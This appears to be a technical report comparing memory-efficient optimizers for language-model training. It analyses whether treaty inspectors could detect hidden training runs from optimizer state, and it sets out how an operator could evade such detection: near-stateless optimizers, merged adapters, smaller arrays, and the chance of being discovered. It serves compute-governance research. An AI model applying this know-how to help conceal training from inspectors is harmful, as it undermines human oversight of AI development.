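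How much state this leaves depends on the model's size. Glentis and colleagues calculate that the embedding and output layers hold more than half the weights of a LLaMA model with 60 million parameters, but only about 10% at a billion. For a model with 7 billion parameters, SWAN keeps 1.05 gigabytes of moments in 16 bits, compared with 27 gigabytes for Adam. The two layers' share of the weights keeps falling in larger models because the vocabulary doesn't have to grow with the rest of the network. In a 70-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a typical width of 8,192, they would have about 520 million weights. Their 32-bit moments would take up 4.2 gigabytes, compared with the 560 gigabytes Adam needs for the whole model.

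An inspector could still recognise those 4.2 gigabytes by the same signs as a full set of moments, but they would be harder to find. The arrays would match the size of two layers instead of the whole model, and would be small enough to hide or move quickly.

Developers can also drop Adam from the first and last layers. Glentis and colleagues trained small LLaMA models with one stateless rule for every weight matrix. They kept Adam only for the negligible share of weights that don't form matrices, such as those in the normalization layers. The table gives the perplexities.

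| Rule for all matrices | 60 million parameters | 130 million | 350 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 30.1 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
| Adam with resets and spike control | 28.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 |
| Sign descent | 54.4 | 40.4 | 28.0 |
| Normalizing columns | 39.9 | 28.9 | 20.4 |
| Whitening | 34.2 | 25.3 | 18.7 |

Whitening alone was 14% worse than ordinary Adam on the smallest model and matched it on the largest, though it remained behind the improved version of Adam. Three model sizes are too few to show whether whitening would still match ordinary Adam in larger models. Normalizing columns takes much less computation and came within 9% of ordinary Adam at 350 million parameters. In the output layer, each column belongs to one token, so this method gives the weights for a rare token as large an update as those for a common one. Glentis and colleagues think this is partly why it works. Their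 own optimizer, SCALE, adds momentum to the output layer, so it keeps some state.

### What remains in memory

An optimizer without state still needs the weights and, for at least part of each step, the gradients. Most developers would also keep master weights. The table compares bytes per parameter for AdamW, three ways of running plain gradient descent, and inference.

| Bytes per parameter | AdamW, mixed precision | Plain SGD, master weights | Plain SGD, 16-bit only | Plain SGD, 16-bit, layer by layer | Inference |
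| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | One layer at a time | – |
| Master weight | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Moments | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 4 | Slightly over 2 | 2 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,120 GB | 560 GB | 280 GB | Slightly over 140 GB | 140 GB |

Master weights persist from step to step, and Mukherjee and colleagues count them as optimizer state. By that definition, ordinary mixed-precision training with plain SGD keeps state. Master weights are also easy to recognise, because rounding each one to 16 bits gives the corresponding weight in the working copy. A server that only runs the model does not need both copies.

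An operator can avoid master weights by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. In the earlier example, ordinary rounding turned 0.999 back into 1 and lost the update. Stochastic rounding would give 0.996, the next 16-bit value down, about a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time, so the result is correct on average. Marek and colleagues found that this brought 16-bit training close to the quality of 32-bit training, even with very small batches. They tested it with Adafactor, which keeps a small amount of state, and not with plain SGD.

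A program can also avoid storing most of the gradients by updating the weights layer by layer during the backward pass and discarding each layer's gradient before moving to the next. Marek and colleagues measured the memory that a 13-billion-parameter model needs when trained this way. A chip with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's 26 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, but not a second array of that size for gradients.

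Updating layer by layer has two main drawbacks. The program can't add up the gradients of several batches before an update, because it would have to store the sum. It also can't limit the size of the whole gradient, a common safeguard against sudden jumps, because it changes some weights before it has computed all the gradients. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum broke down without this safeguard at large batch sizes but did equally well with or without it at small ones. A run with small batches, stochastic rounding and layer-by-layer updates could therefore keep little more in memory than an inference server does: the weights, some activations, and the gradient of one layer at a time.

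## Optimizers that keep a smaller state

Most memory-saving optimizers keep some of Adam's state. They store one of its two averages, compress both, or keep full averages for only a few layers. Adam's second average, v, which tracks the size of each weight's gradients, can shrink to almost nothing with little harm to training. The first, m, which averages the gradients themselves, is harder to compress. Even so, two optimizers have trained models with 7 billion parameters while keeping full averages for only a few percent of the weights.

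One 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the size of the attention matrices in Meta's LLaMA 7B, makes the methods easy to compare. It has 16.8 million weights, which take 34 megabytes at 16 bits each. Adam's two averages add 33.6 million numbers, or 134 megabytes at 32 bits each. The sizes below are also for 32-bit numbers unless a method uses fewer bits, and they leave out master weights.

### One average instead of two

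Lion, which *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced, keeps m and drops v. It looks only at the sign of an average, so every weight moves by the full learning rate at every step:

c = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new weight = old weight − learning rate × sign of c

m = 0.99 × old m + 0.01 × g

In the earlier Adam example, where the weight has gradients of 4 and −2, Lion lowers the weight and then raises it by the same amount. After one step m is only 0.04, so the new gradient outweighs it. Later in a run, Lion's m covers about ten times as many past steps as Adam's, which steadies the sign of the update. For the example matrix, Lion keeps 16.8 million numbers, or 67 megabytes.

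In *SAGE*, Lee and Kim (2026) trained LLaMA-style models with Lion and AdamW. At 0.6 billion parameters, Lion reached a perplexity of 26.6 and AdamW 31.7. At 1.3 billion, Lion reached 28.4 and AdamW 27.8. The larger Lion model should not have done worse than the smaller one on the same text, so its learning rate was probably wrong. Lee and Kim also took AdamW's learning rate from earlier work and only checked that higher ones didn't help. The results are good evidence that Lion can train such models, but they don't reliably show which optimizer is better.

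Muon also keeps one number per weight, but it treats the numbers for each weight matrix as a matrix. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that Muon adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, then updates the weights using the orthogonal matrix nearest to that sum.

Multiplying by a matrix usually stretches some directions more than others. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so no single direction dominates the update. The gradient from the SinkGD example, with rows (4, 3) and (0.2, −0.1), stretches one direction by 5.0 and another by 0.2. The nearest orthogonal matrix has rows (0.79, 0.62) and (0.62, −0.79).

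Finding that matrix exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides the starting matrix by its overall length, then applies a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each round changes every stretch x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. In the example, the smaller stretch is 0.04 after the division and becomes 0.14, 0.46, 1.16, 0.81 and 0.95 over the five rounds. The larger one starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.70. The result is only roughly orthogonal, but training works well with it. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that training works better when the gradients are added up before this procedure rather than after it.

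For the example matrix, the five rounds take about 120,000 operations per weight, compared with a dozen for Adam. That is only 2% of the arithmetic in a step with a million tokens. As with SWAN, the work is mostly matrix multiplication, so power may drop less during the update than it does with Adam.

*MuonQ* (2026) cites tests on models with up to 16 billion parameters in which Muon needed as little as half the computation of AdamW. At a billion parameters, Glentis and colleagues found that Muon reached a perplexity of 13.7, much better than ordinary Adam (15.8) but slightly worse than the stabilized version of Adam (13.3). Their 350-million-parameter model reached a lower perplexity with Muon than with ordinary Adam, even when the Adam run used four times as much text. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon and similar optimizers have begun to replace AdamW in language-model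 training. Like SWAN and SinkGD, Muon normally leaves the embedding and normalization layers to AdamW, so some second moments remain in memory.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant of Muon that needs no separate memory for its momentum. Instead of clearing the gradients after an update, the program can shrink them and add the next batch's gradients, so that one array holds both the gradients and the momentum. An inspector who counted arrays would find only weights and gradients, but the gradient array is still optimizer state because it carries information from one step to the next.

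### Compressing the second average

*Adafactor* (2018) introduced this approach, replacing v with running averages of its row and column sums. To estimate v for one weight, the program multiplies the sum for the weight's row by the sum for its column and divides by the total for the matrix. The table shows this calculation for the squares of the four gradients in the Muon example. The row sums are 25 and 0.05, the column sums are 16.04 and 9.01, and the total is 25.05.

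| Weight | Squared gradient | Adafactor's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1, column 1 | 16 | 16.01 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 9 | 8.99 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |

The estimates are nearly exact in the first row and off by up to 80% in the second, but all have the right order of magnitude. For the example matrix, Adafactor keeps 4,096 row sums and 4,096 column sums. These 8,192 numbers replace 16.8 million and take up 33 kilobytes. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Adafactor's designers also proposed dropping the first moment, which would leave the sums as its entire state for the matrix.

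The original Adafactor matched Adam's published results on English–German translation without a first moment. Researchers have often restored the first moment in later work on language models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did so in *GaLore* to avoid a loss of quality. Restoring it raises the state for the example matrix to 67 megabytes.

Adam-mini, from 2024, keeps m for every weight but uses a single value of v for a whole block of weights, such as all those belonging to one attention head. If the example matrix has 32 heads, it needs only 32 values of v. AdamPM, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses much smaller groups of neighbouring weights:

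v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × mean of g² over the group

If two neighbouring weights have first gradients of 4 and 3, their mean square is 12.5, so AdamPM divides both gradients by its square root, 3.54. The weights then move by 1.13 and 0.85 times the learning rate, whereas Adam would move both by the learning rate. With groups of eight, AdamPM keeps 18.9 million numbers for the example matrix, which take up 75 megabytes.

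Ji and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 1.3 billion parameters and got a perplexity of 14.83 with Adam and 14.73 with AdamPM in groups of eight. Perplexity rose to 15.54 when a whole row shared one value of v, and it was 15.72 with Adam-mini. They ran Adam-mini with settings they had chosen for Adam, so it might do better with settings chosen for it. They didn't have enough computing power for full runs at 7 billion parameters or more.

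Pooling m severely harmed training in a 130-million-parameter model. When each pair of neighbouring weights shared one value of m, perplexity rose from 23 to 206. Neighbouring gradients tend to be similar in size but often differ in sign, so averaging them destroys the information about which way each weight should move. Removing v saves nearly half of Adam's state with little loss in performance, but shrinking m requires a different method.

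### Low-rank projection

GaLore shrinks both averages by running Adam on a smaller version of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gradient matrices of a language model become approximately low-rank during training, which means that a small number of directions account for most of their content. GaLore finds the r most important directions in the current gradient G and stores them as the columns of a matrix P. It then takes three actions at each step:

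R = Pᵀ × G

N = Adam's step for R

new weights = old weights − learning rate × α × P × N

The first line compresses the gradient, and the third expands Adam's step back to full size. The constant α scales the step. GaLore computes a new P every few hundred steps, so the weights can eventually change in every direction.

At a rank of 1,024, P has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, while m and v each have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. Each matrix contains 4.2 million numbers. Together, the 12.6 million numbers take up 50 megabytes, three-eighths the size of Adam's state.

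Zhao and colleagues used this rank to train LLaMA 7B on 19.7 billion tokens, storing the state in 8 bits. The final perplexity was 14.65, compared with 14.61 for 8-bit Adam. By also updating the weights layer by layer, they reduced training memory to 22 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Developers can reduce the rank further if they train for more steps. In a test on a model with 130 million parameters, rank 128 reached a lower loss after 80,000 steps than rank 512 did after 20,000.

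Su, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GaLore 2*, extended the comparison by training LLaMA 7B on 500 billion tokens with 256 H100 chips, again at rank 1,024. GaLore was slightly behind 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens, ahead for most of the next 200 billion, and level at the end. The two models also had similar average benchmark scores, but this is weak evidence that they were equally capable, because both scored close to chance on several of the tests. Each run took about 2 × 10^22 operations, twice the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval.

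The original method for finding P took up to 20 minutes each time for a model of this size, so Su and colleagues used an approximation that was 15 times faster. They also measured that GaLore reduced memory use from 77.6 to 72.8 gigabytes per chip when two chips shared the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. An inspector could not reliably detect a difference that small from total memory use.

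*Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's remaining shortfall to the part of the gradient that the projection discards. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) corrects for that part and reports a lower loss than AdamW at every model size tested, while keeping less optimizer state.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *APOLLO*, reduce the state further by using the compressed gradient only to decide how large each step should be. Their optimizer, APOLLO, multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a small matrix R and runs Adam on R. For each column, it compares the length of Adam's step with the length of R. It then multiplies the same column of the full gradient by that ratio and uses the result to change the weights. For column j:

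scale = length of column j of Adam's step for R ÷ length of column j of R

The direction of the update comes mainly from the current gradient, so APOLLO doesn't need a full-size m. It also doesn't store the random matrix, which the program can regenerate from a short seed. At a rank of 256, it keeps 2.1 million numbers for the example matrix, or 8.4 megabytes. A smaller version, APOLLO-Mini, uses a rank of 1 and a single scale for the whole matrix, and keeps 8,194 numbers, or 33 kilobytes.

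Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on 19.7 billion tokens and reached a perplexity of 13.02 with APOLLO and 13.09 with APOLLO-Mini. They compared these results with the same 8-bit Adam run, which Zhao and colleagues had not tuned, so the gap probably overstates APOLLO's advantage. Other researchers' results for APOLLO conflict. Glentis and colleagues reached 13.5 with APOLLO-Mini at a billion parameters, close to stabilized Adam, but they had to lower APOLLO's learning rate because training broke down at the default. Lee and Kim got a perplexity of 39.5 with APOLLO at 1.3 billion parameters, much worse than their 27.8 with AdamW.

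The memory figure reported for APOLLO-Mini also depends on which layers are counted. Zhu and colleagues list its optimizer state for the 7-billion-parameter model as 0.0 gigabytes. Glentis and colleagues calculate about 1.05 gigabytes at 16 bits because they include the embedding and output layers, which still use Adam.

### Fewer bits per number

A program can also keep both of Adam's averages and store each number in fewer bits. The original 8-bit Adam, from 2022, needs 34 megabytes instead of 134 for the example matrix, plus a small amount for its scales.

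Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues at the software company Databricks found a simpler way to do this. Their program splits v into groups of 32 entries and takes the square root of each entry. It then divides each root by the largest root in its group and rounds the result to one of 256 levels. The table shows why the square root matters, using a group whose largest entry is 0.016.

| True value of v | Value recovered without square roots | Value recovered with square roots |
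| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000125 | 0.000098 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0000089 |

If v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is rounded without first taking square roots, the smallest entry becomes zero. Adam would then divide by a number close to zero, and the weight would jump. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found that training failed when they rounded the state without first transforming it. They use a different formula for m, the running average of gradients, because it can be negative.

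They also shrink the master weights. A program that keeps both a 32-bit weight and its 16-bit copy stores much of the same information twice. Their program keeps the 16-bit copy and adds one byte that records how far the true weight is from it. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.999 rounds to 1 in 16 bits. The extra byte holds −33, representing a correction of −0.001015, so the program recovers 0.998985. Small updates can therefore still add up.

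With 16-bit gradients, these changes reduce Adam's total from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 if the program discards each gradient right after using it. Peak memory for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B fell by 35%, with no measurable loss of quality. Checkpoints shrink from 12 bytes per parameter to 5. This makes a saved run 2.5 times the size of the finished 16-bit model instead of six, so its size is weaker evidence of training.

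Muon's state can be stored at even lower precision. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) found that an 8-bit version matched full-precision Muon on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. *MuonQ* uses 4 bits per number, which reduces the state for the example matrix to about 8.4 megabytes. The program still keeps one number for each weight, so the array has the same shape as the weight matrix.

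### State for only one or two layers

SCALE, Glentis and colleagues' optimizer, normalizes the columns of every gradient matrix and keeps momentum only for the output layer. It therefore keeps no state for the example matrix, which is not in that layer. They chose the output layer because its gradients vary most from batch to batch, so averaging them helps most there. In a model with 350 million parameters, adding this momentum lowered perplexity from 20.4 to 16.3.

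At a billion parameters, SCALE reached a perplexity of 13.5, close to stabilized Adam's 13.3. On LLaMA 7B with 19.7 billion tokens, it reached 12.6, compared with 12.7 for Muon, though the researchers had the resources for only one run of each. They then trained the same model on 100 billion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, but had no Adam run to compare it with. For this model, SCALE's state takes up 0.26 gigabytes at 16 bits, about 1% of Adam's 27.

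Lee and Kim's optimizer, SAGE, keeps state mainly for the embedding layer and uses the stateless SinkGD for the matrices inside the model. In the embedding layer it works like Lion, but it also keeps a running average of gradient size in each column and takes smaller steps in columns where that average is unusually high. This adds a negligible amount of state, one number per column.

SAGE reached a perplexity of 24.3 at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 27.8 for AdamW and 28.7 for SinkGD with AdamW on the embedding layer. SAGE's optimizer state was a tenth the size of AdamW's. The doubts about Lee and Kim's choice of learning rates apply here too.

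When Lee and Kim used SinkGD for every matrix, including the embedding layer, perplexity rose to 98.8. They concluded that optimizers without state can't handle embeddings. SCALE is a counterexample. It keeps no state for the embedding layer, and when Glentis and colleagues added momentum there in the 350-million-parameter model, perplexity improved only from 16.3 to 16.1. The two results may differ partly because of vocabulary size. Lee and Kim's vocabulary had 128,000 tokens, four times as many as in Glentis and colleagues' LLaMA models, so each rare token appeared less often.

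Fine-tuning seems to need even less state. Jiang, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, keep only a few low-precision gradient components per column. They fine-tuned OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, with 0.16 gigabytes of state, compared with 27.7 for 8-bit AdamW. They report similar accuracy and speed. Peak memory was 27.5 gigabytes, of which the model's 16-bit weights took up 26.

### Adapters

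Adapter training uses ordinary Adam with full averages, but only for a small number of added weights. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the program freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + B × A

At a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the example matrix. Adam keeps two numbers for each weight, which take up about one megabyte in total.

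The saving is clearest in a large model. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices each. A rank-16 adapter on every one of these matrices has 207 million weights, 0.3% of the model's total. The table compares training this adapter with training the whole model in mixed precision, excluding activations.

| Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model | All weights | Rank-16 adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
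| Frozen 16-bit weights | – | 140 GB |
| Trainable weights, master weights and gradients | 560 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 560 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Total | 1,120 GB | 143 GB |

Two H100s can serve this model. They could also hold everything in the second column, with about 17 gigabytes left for activations. The 1.7 gigabytes of optimizer state would be no larger than the key-value cache for one text of about 5,000 tokens.

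Training an adapter reduces computation much less than it reduces the optimizer state. The program still runs the forward pass through every frozen weight and sends gradients back through every layer. It skips only the gradients for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. Under MIRI's draft, the operator could train an adapter for this model on about 360 billion tokens before reaching the limit of 10^23 operations for further training. An inspector who judged the scale of training by the size of the optimizer state would greatly underestimate it.

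Small adapters can change what a model does almost as effectively as full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on eight language tasks. It averaged 85.6 with a rank-4 adapter and 86.3 when they trained all the weights. Researchers disagree about how widely this holds. Glentis and colleagues describe adapter methods as competitive with full fine-tuning, while Zhao and colleagues cite work in which LoRA, an adapter method, did worse.

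Adapters are much worse for training a model from scratch. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at a billion parameters, LoRA reached a perplexity of 19.2, compared with 15.6 for Adam on all the weights. A variant called ReLoRA periodically merges the adapter into the main weights and starts a new one so that the changes build up, but this only lowered the perplexity to 18.3. An operator can also merge a finished adapter into the main weights, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size and no separate adapter for an inspector to find.

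### How the methods compare

The table below is an original calculation for LLaMA 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. It uses the 16-byte convention from *ZeRO*, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also follows. Weights, gradients and master weights therefore take a total of 8 bytes per parameter for every method except the adapter. Each number in the optimizer state takes 4 bytes, except in the 8-bit and 4-bit methods. If a method normally leaves the embedding and output layers to Adam, the table includes Adam's state for those layers. The calculation assumes that SAGE handles both layers itself. For the adapter, it divides the bytes by the number of parameters in the whole model.

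| Method | State numbers per weight | State, bytes per parameter | Total, bytes per parameter | State for LLaMA 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 2.00 | 8.00 | 16.0 | 53.9 GB |
| AdamPM, groups of 8 | 1.13 | 4.50 | 12.5 | 30.3 GB |
| Muon | 1.04 | 4.16 | 12.2 | 28.0 GB |
| Lion, Adam-mini, or Adafactor with first moment | 1.00 | 4.00 | 12.0 | 27.0 GB |
| GaLore, rank 1,024 | 0.70 | 2.79 | 10.8 | 18.8 GB |
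| 8-bit Adam | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 13.5 GB |
| 4-bit Muon | 1.04 | 0.79 | 8.8 | 5.3 GB |
| APOLLO, rank 256 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 8.8 | 5.3 GB |
| APOLLO-Mini, SWAN or SinkGD | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 2.1 GB |
| SAGE | 0.04 | 0.16 | 8.2 | 1.0 GB |
| SCALE | 0.02 | 0.08 | 8.1 | 0.5 GB |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.3 GB |
| Adafactor without first moment | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 8.0 | 0.01 GB |
| Plain gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |

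"Has optimizer state" is a useful description when the optimizer stores about one number or more per weight. The state then includes at least one extra array with an entry for every weight, which an inspector who can read the memory could look for. The number of entries matters more than the number of bytes. In this model, 4-bit Muon and APOLLO take up the same amount of memory, but only Muon keeps such an array. GaLore is a borderline case because its arrays don't have the shape of the weight matrices, but together they take up more memory than the 16-bit weights needed to serve the model.

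For APOLLO and the optimizers with smaller states, the description is still true but of little use to an inspector. Their states range from 5.3 gigabytes down to 10 megabytes, and the key-value cache on a serving chip could easily be larger. The cache for one text of about 4,000 tokens would take up as much memory as SinkGD's 2.1-gigabyte state. At the bottom of the range, the description also separates operators who are doing nearly the same thing. SCALE and plain gradient descent both train all 6.7 billion weights, and their memory needs differ by only 1%, but only SCALE keeps optimizer state.

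## What leaving Adam costs in large training runs

Developers seem to lose little or nothing by halving Adam's state, and several companies have trained very large models that way. Removing the state entirely is much less well tested. No published study appears to have compared a stateless optimizer with an equally well-tuned Adam beyond about a billion parameters, so it is unknown how much extra computation a large stateless run would need. Even if it needed twice as much, a run that takes 10^25 operations with Adam would cost only about $14 million more at the rental price assumed below.

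### What equal tuning shows

Most figures on new optimizers come from their designers, who have little reason to tune Adam as carefully as their own methods. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with the same care. They trained LLaMA-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, mostly on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Twenty is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

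For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or batch size, and kept the change if it clearly lowered the final loss, repeating this until no single change helped. After doing this for six combinations of model size and data, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. They checked one prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

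"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" measures an optimizer's speed-up by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, so a speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would need 40% more text. Many earlier papers had used the published GPT-3 settings for AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a weak baseline could explain many claims of doubled speed. Against the tuned AdamW, no optimizer had a speed-up above about 1.4, and the best ones fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.0% on ten tests with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

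In tests on models of up to 520 million parameters, Lion and Adam-mini, which keep about one number per weight instead of two, were at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster. Lion's disadvantage grew with model size, while Adam-mini's shrank. Muon, which also keeps about one number per weight, needed about 10% less text than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but its matrix multiplications can add up to 10% to the time for each step, which could roughly cancel out that saving.

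Some of the fastest optimizers keep more information than Muon. Soap and Kron overtook Muon on some models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. Both keep statistics about the size of past gradients, and Wen and colleagues suspect that these statistics become more useful as a model sees more text. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) describes AdEMAMix, which adds a third running average to Adam's two. With AdEMAMix, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 101 billion tokens matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. A developer who cares only about speed might therefore choose an optimizer with more state than Adam.

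Independent comparisons rank optimizers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which covers models with up to 720 million parameters, ranked two Adam variants, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while the other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000. Xu concludes that no optimizer can replace AdamW in every setting.

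Neither comparison included a stateless optimizer, so the best evidence on how much extra training text these optimizers need is indirect. Marek and colleagues matched AdamW with plain gradient descent at 1.3 billion parameters, but their AdamW used the GPT-3 settings. If better tuning would have helped that run as much as it helped Wen and colleagues' small model, plain gradient descent would need up to twice as much text as a tuned AdamW. SinkGD came close to a stabilized Adam at a similar size, so a stateless optimizer at a billion parameters could need anywhere from barely more text than Adam to twice as much, depending on the method.

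### What developers of large models use

Developers were shrinking Adam's state before Muon. Google trained its T5 models, with up to 11 billion parameters, with Adafactor in 2019. It also used Adafactor for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022, but without compressing the second moment, so PaLM's optimizer still kept two numbers per parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW in 2024 but stored both moments in 16 bits, which reduced them from 8 bytes per parameter to 4.

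Muon has since spread among developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table lists five of these models. All are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The "active" column gives the number of weights that process each token. The operation counts are estimates that assume six operations per active weight per token.

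| Model | Parameters | Active | Training tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 1.7 trillion | 32–64 billion | 33 trillion | About 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4 × 10^24 |

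The sizes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are rough because they come from a comparison with V4.1-Flash. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to the list of models trained with Muon.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had to solve a new problem before it could use Muon at this scale. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test run with 53 billion parameters in which the attention scores, which determine how strongly one token draws on another, grew past 1,000. Scores that large can make training break down, and Moonshot saw the problem less often with AdamW. It solved this by shrinking the weights responsible whenever a score passed 100, and the full run on 15.5 trillion tokens had no sudden jumps in the loss. The fix adds no running averages, so the optimizer still keeps one number per weight. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up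 4.2 terabytes for Kimi K2, compared with 8.3 for Adam's two moments.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also reports a run without jumps in the loss. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a version of Muon that updates each attention head separately, and Kimi (2026) lists this among the changes that made training stable at 2.8 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in removing second moments. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used Muon for most of the model but kept AdamW for the embedding and output layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 196 billion additional parameters in large lookup tables. Adam's moments for these tables would need 1.6 terabytes at 32 bits. To save memory, DeepSeek kept only momentum for the tables and for the embedding and output layers, and rescaled each update's rows and columns much as SinkGD does. Unlike SinkGD, this method still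 keeps state, because it rescales an average over many steps. DeepSeek reports that the method also worked better than Adam.

AdamW remains in V4.1-Flash only for small items such as normalization weights and biases, so an inspector who searched memory for v would find almost nothing. The momentum would still be there, with one entry for nearly every weight, but the inspector would need two copies of the memory to tell it from another model's weights.

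Changing optimizers also takes engineering work. Adam updates each weight separately, so a program can split its state among chips at any point, but Muon's update uses a whole matrix at once. *Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot's success with Muon depended on favourable conditions, including small matrices and older training software that happened to split the state conveniently. DeepSeek instead wrote its own scheme to assign whole matrices to chips. The scheme usually adds less than 10% to memory use, and some chips repeat each other's updates. DeepSeek has published the method, so later developers can copy it. A stateless optimizer that whitens each matrix, such as SWAN, would also be harder to split among chips, while plain gradient descent would not.

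None of these companies appears to have trained a full-size AdamW model for comparison, so their runs show that Muon works at about 10^25 operations but not that it matches AdamW at that scale. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Still, Moonshot and DeepSeek chose Muon for very expensive runs after their own tests, so they probably did not expect it to perform much worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published which optimizers they use for their leading models.

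### The price in money and time

The costs in the table below are based on the assumption that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak. A run of 10^25 operations then takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips, and costs $13.9 million. The costs change in proportion to the rental price.

| Extra computation for the same loss | Extra cost | Extra time on 10,000 H100s |
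| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $0.7 million | 1.4 days |
| 10% | $1.4 million | 2.9 days |
| 30% | $4.2 million | 8.7 days |
| 100% | $13.9 million | 29 days |

The 5% row uses the worst result that Wen and colleagues found for Lion and Adam-mini. The 100% row is a pessimistic guess for a stateless optimizer. For a run of 10^24 operations, the scale at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, every cost is a tenth as large. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 10,000 of them would cost more than $300 million. Another $14 million would hardly deter a state that already had the chips.

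Extra time could matter more to an evader, because a longer run is more likely to be discovered. If inspectors had a 2% chance of discovering a hidden run each day, they would discover a 29-day run 44% of the time and a 58-day run 69% of the time. A less efficient optimizer also hurts an operator who wants to stay under a legal limit on operations, because the extra operations count toward the limit. With a method that needs 30% more computation, a run at the 10^24 limit would produce a model only as good as one that AdamW could train with 7.7 × 10^23 operations.

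Very small batches make a large run slow, and spending more can't easily speed it up, because training steps have to happen one after another. Marek and colleagues' largest run with plain gradient descent used 2,048 tokens per step. At that batch size, Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens would take 8.3 billion steps, or 26 years at ten steps per second. Arcee increased its batch size to 134 million tokens, which would cover the same text in about 127,000 steps. A stateless optimizer for a large run would therefore have to work with large batches, as SWAN and SinkGD are meant to.

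### What the freed memory is worth

Dropping the state saves memory, which could offset some of the extra computation. Ranganath notes that an optimizer with less state may allow larger batches or longer texts. Xu gives the example of a method that learns no more from each token than Adam but finishes sooner because it leaves room for a batch four times larger. This helps most when memory limits the batch size, which is less likely on a large cluster.

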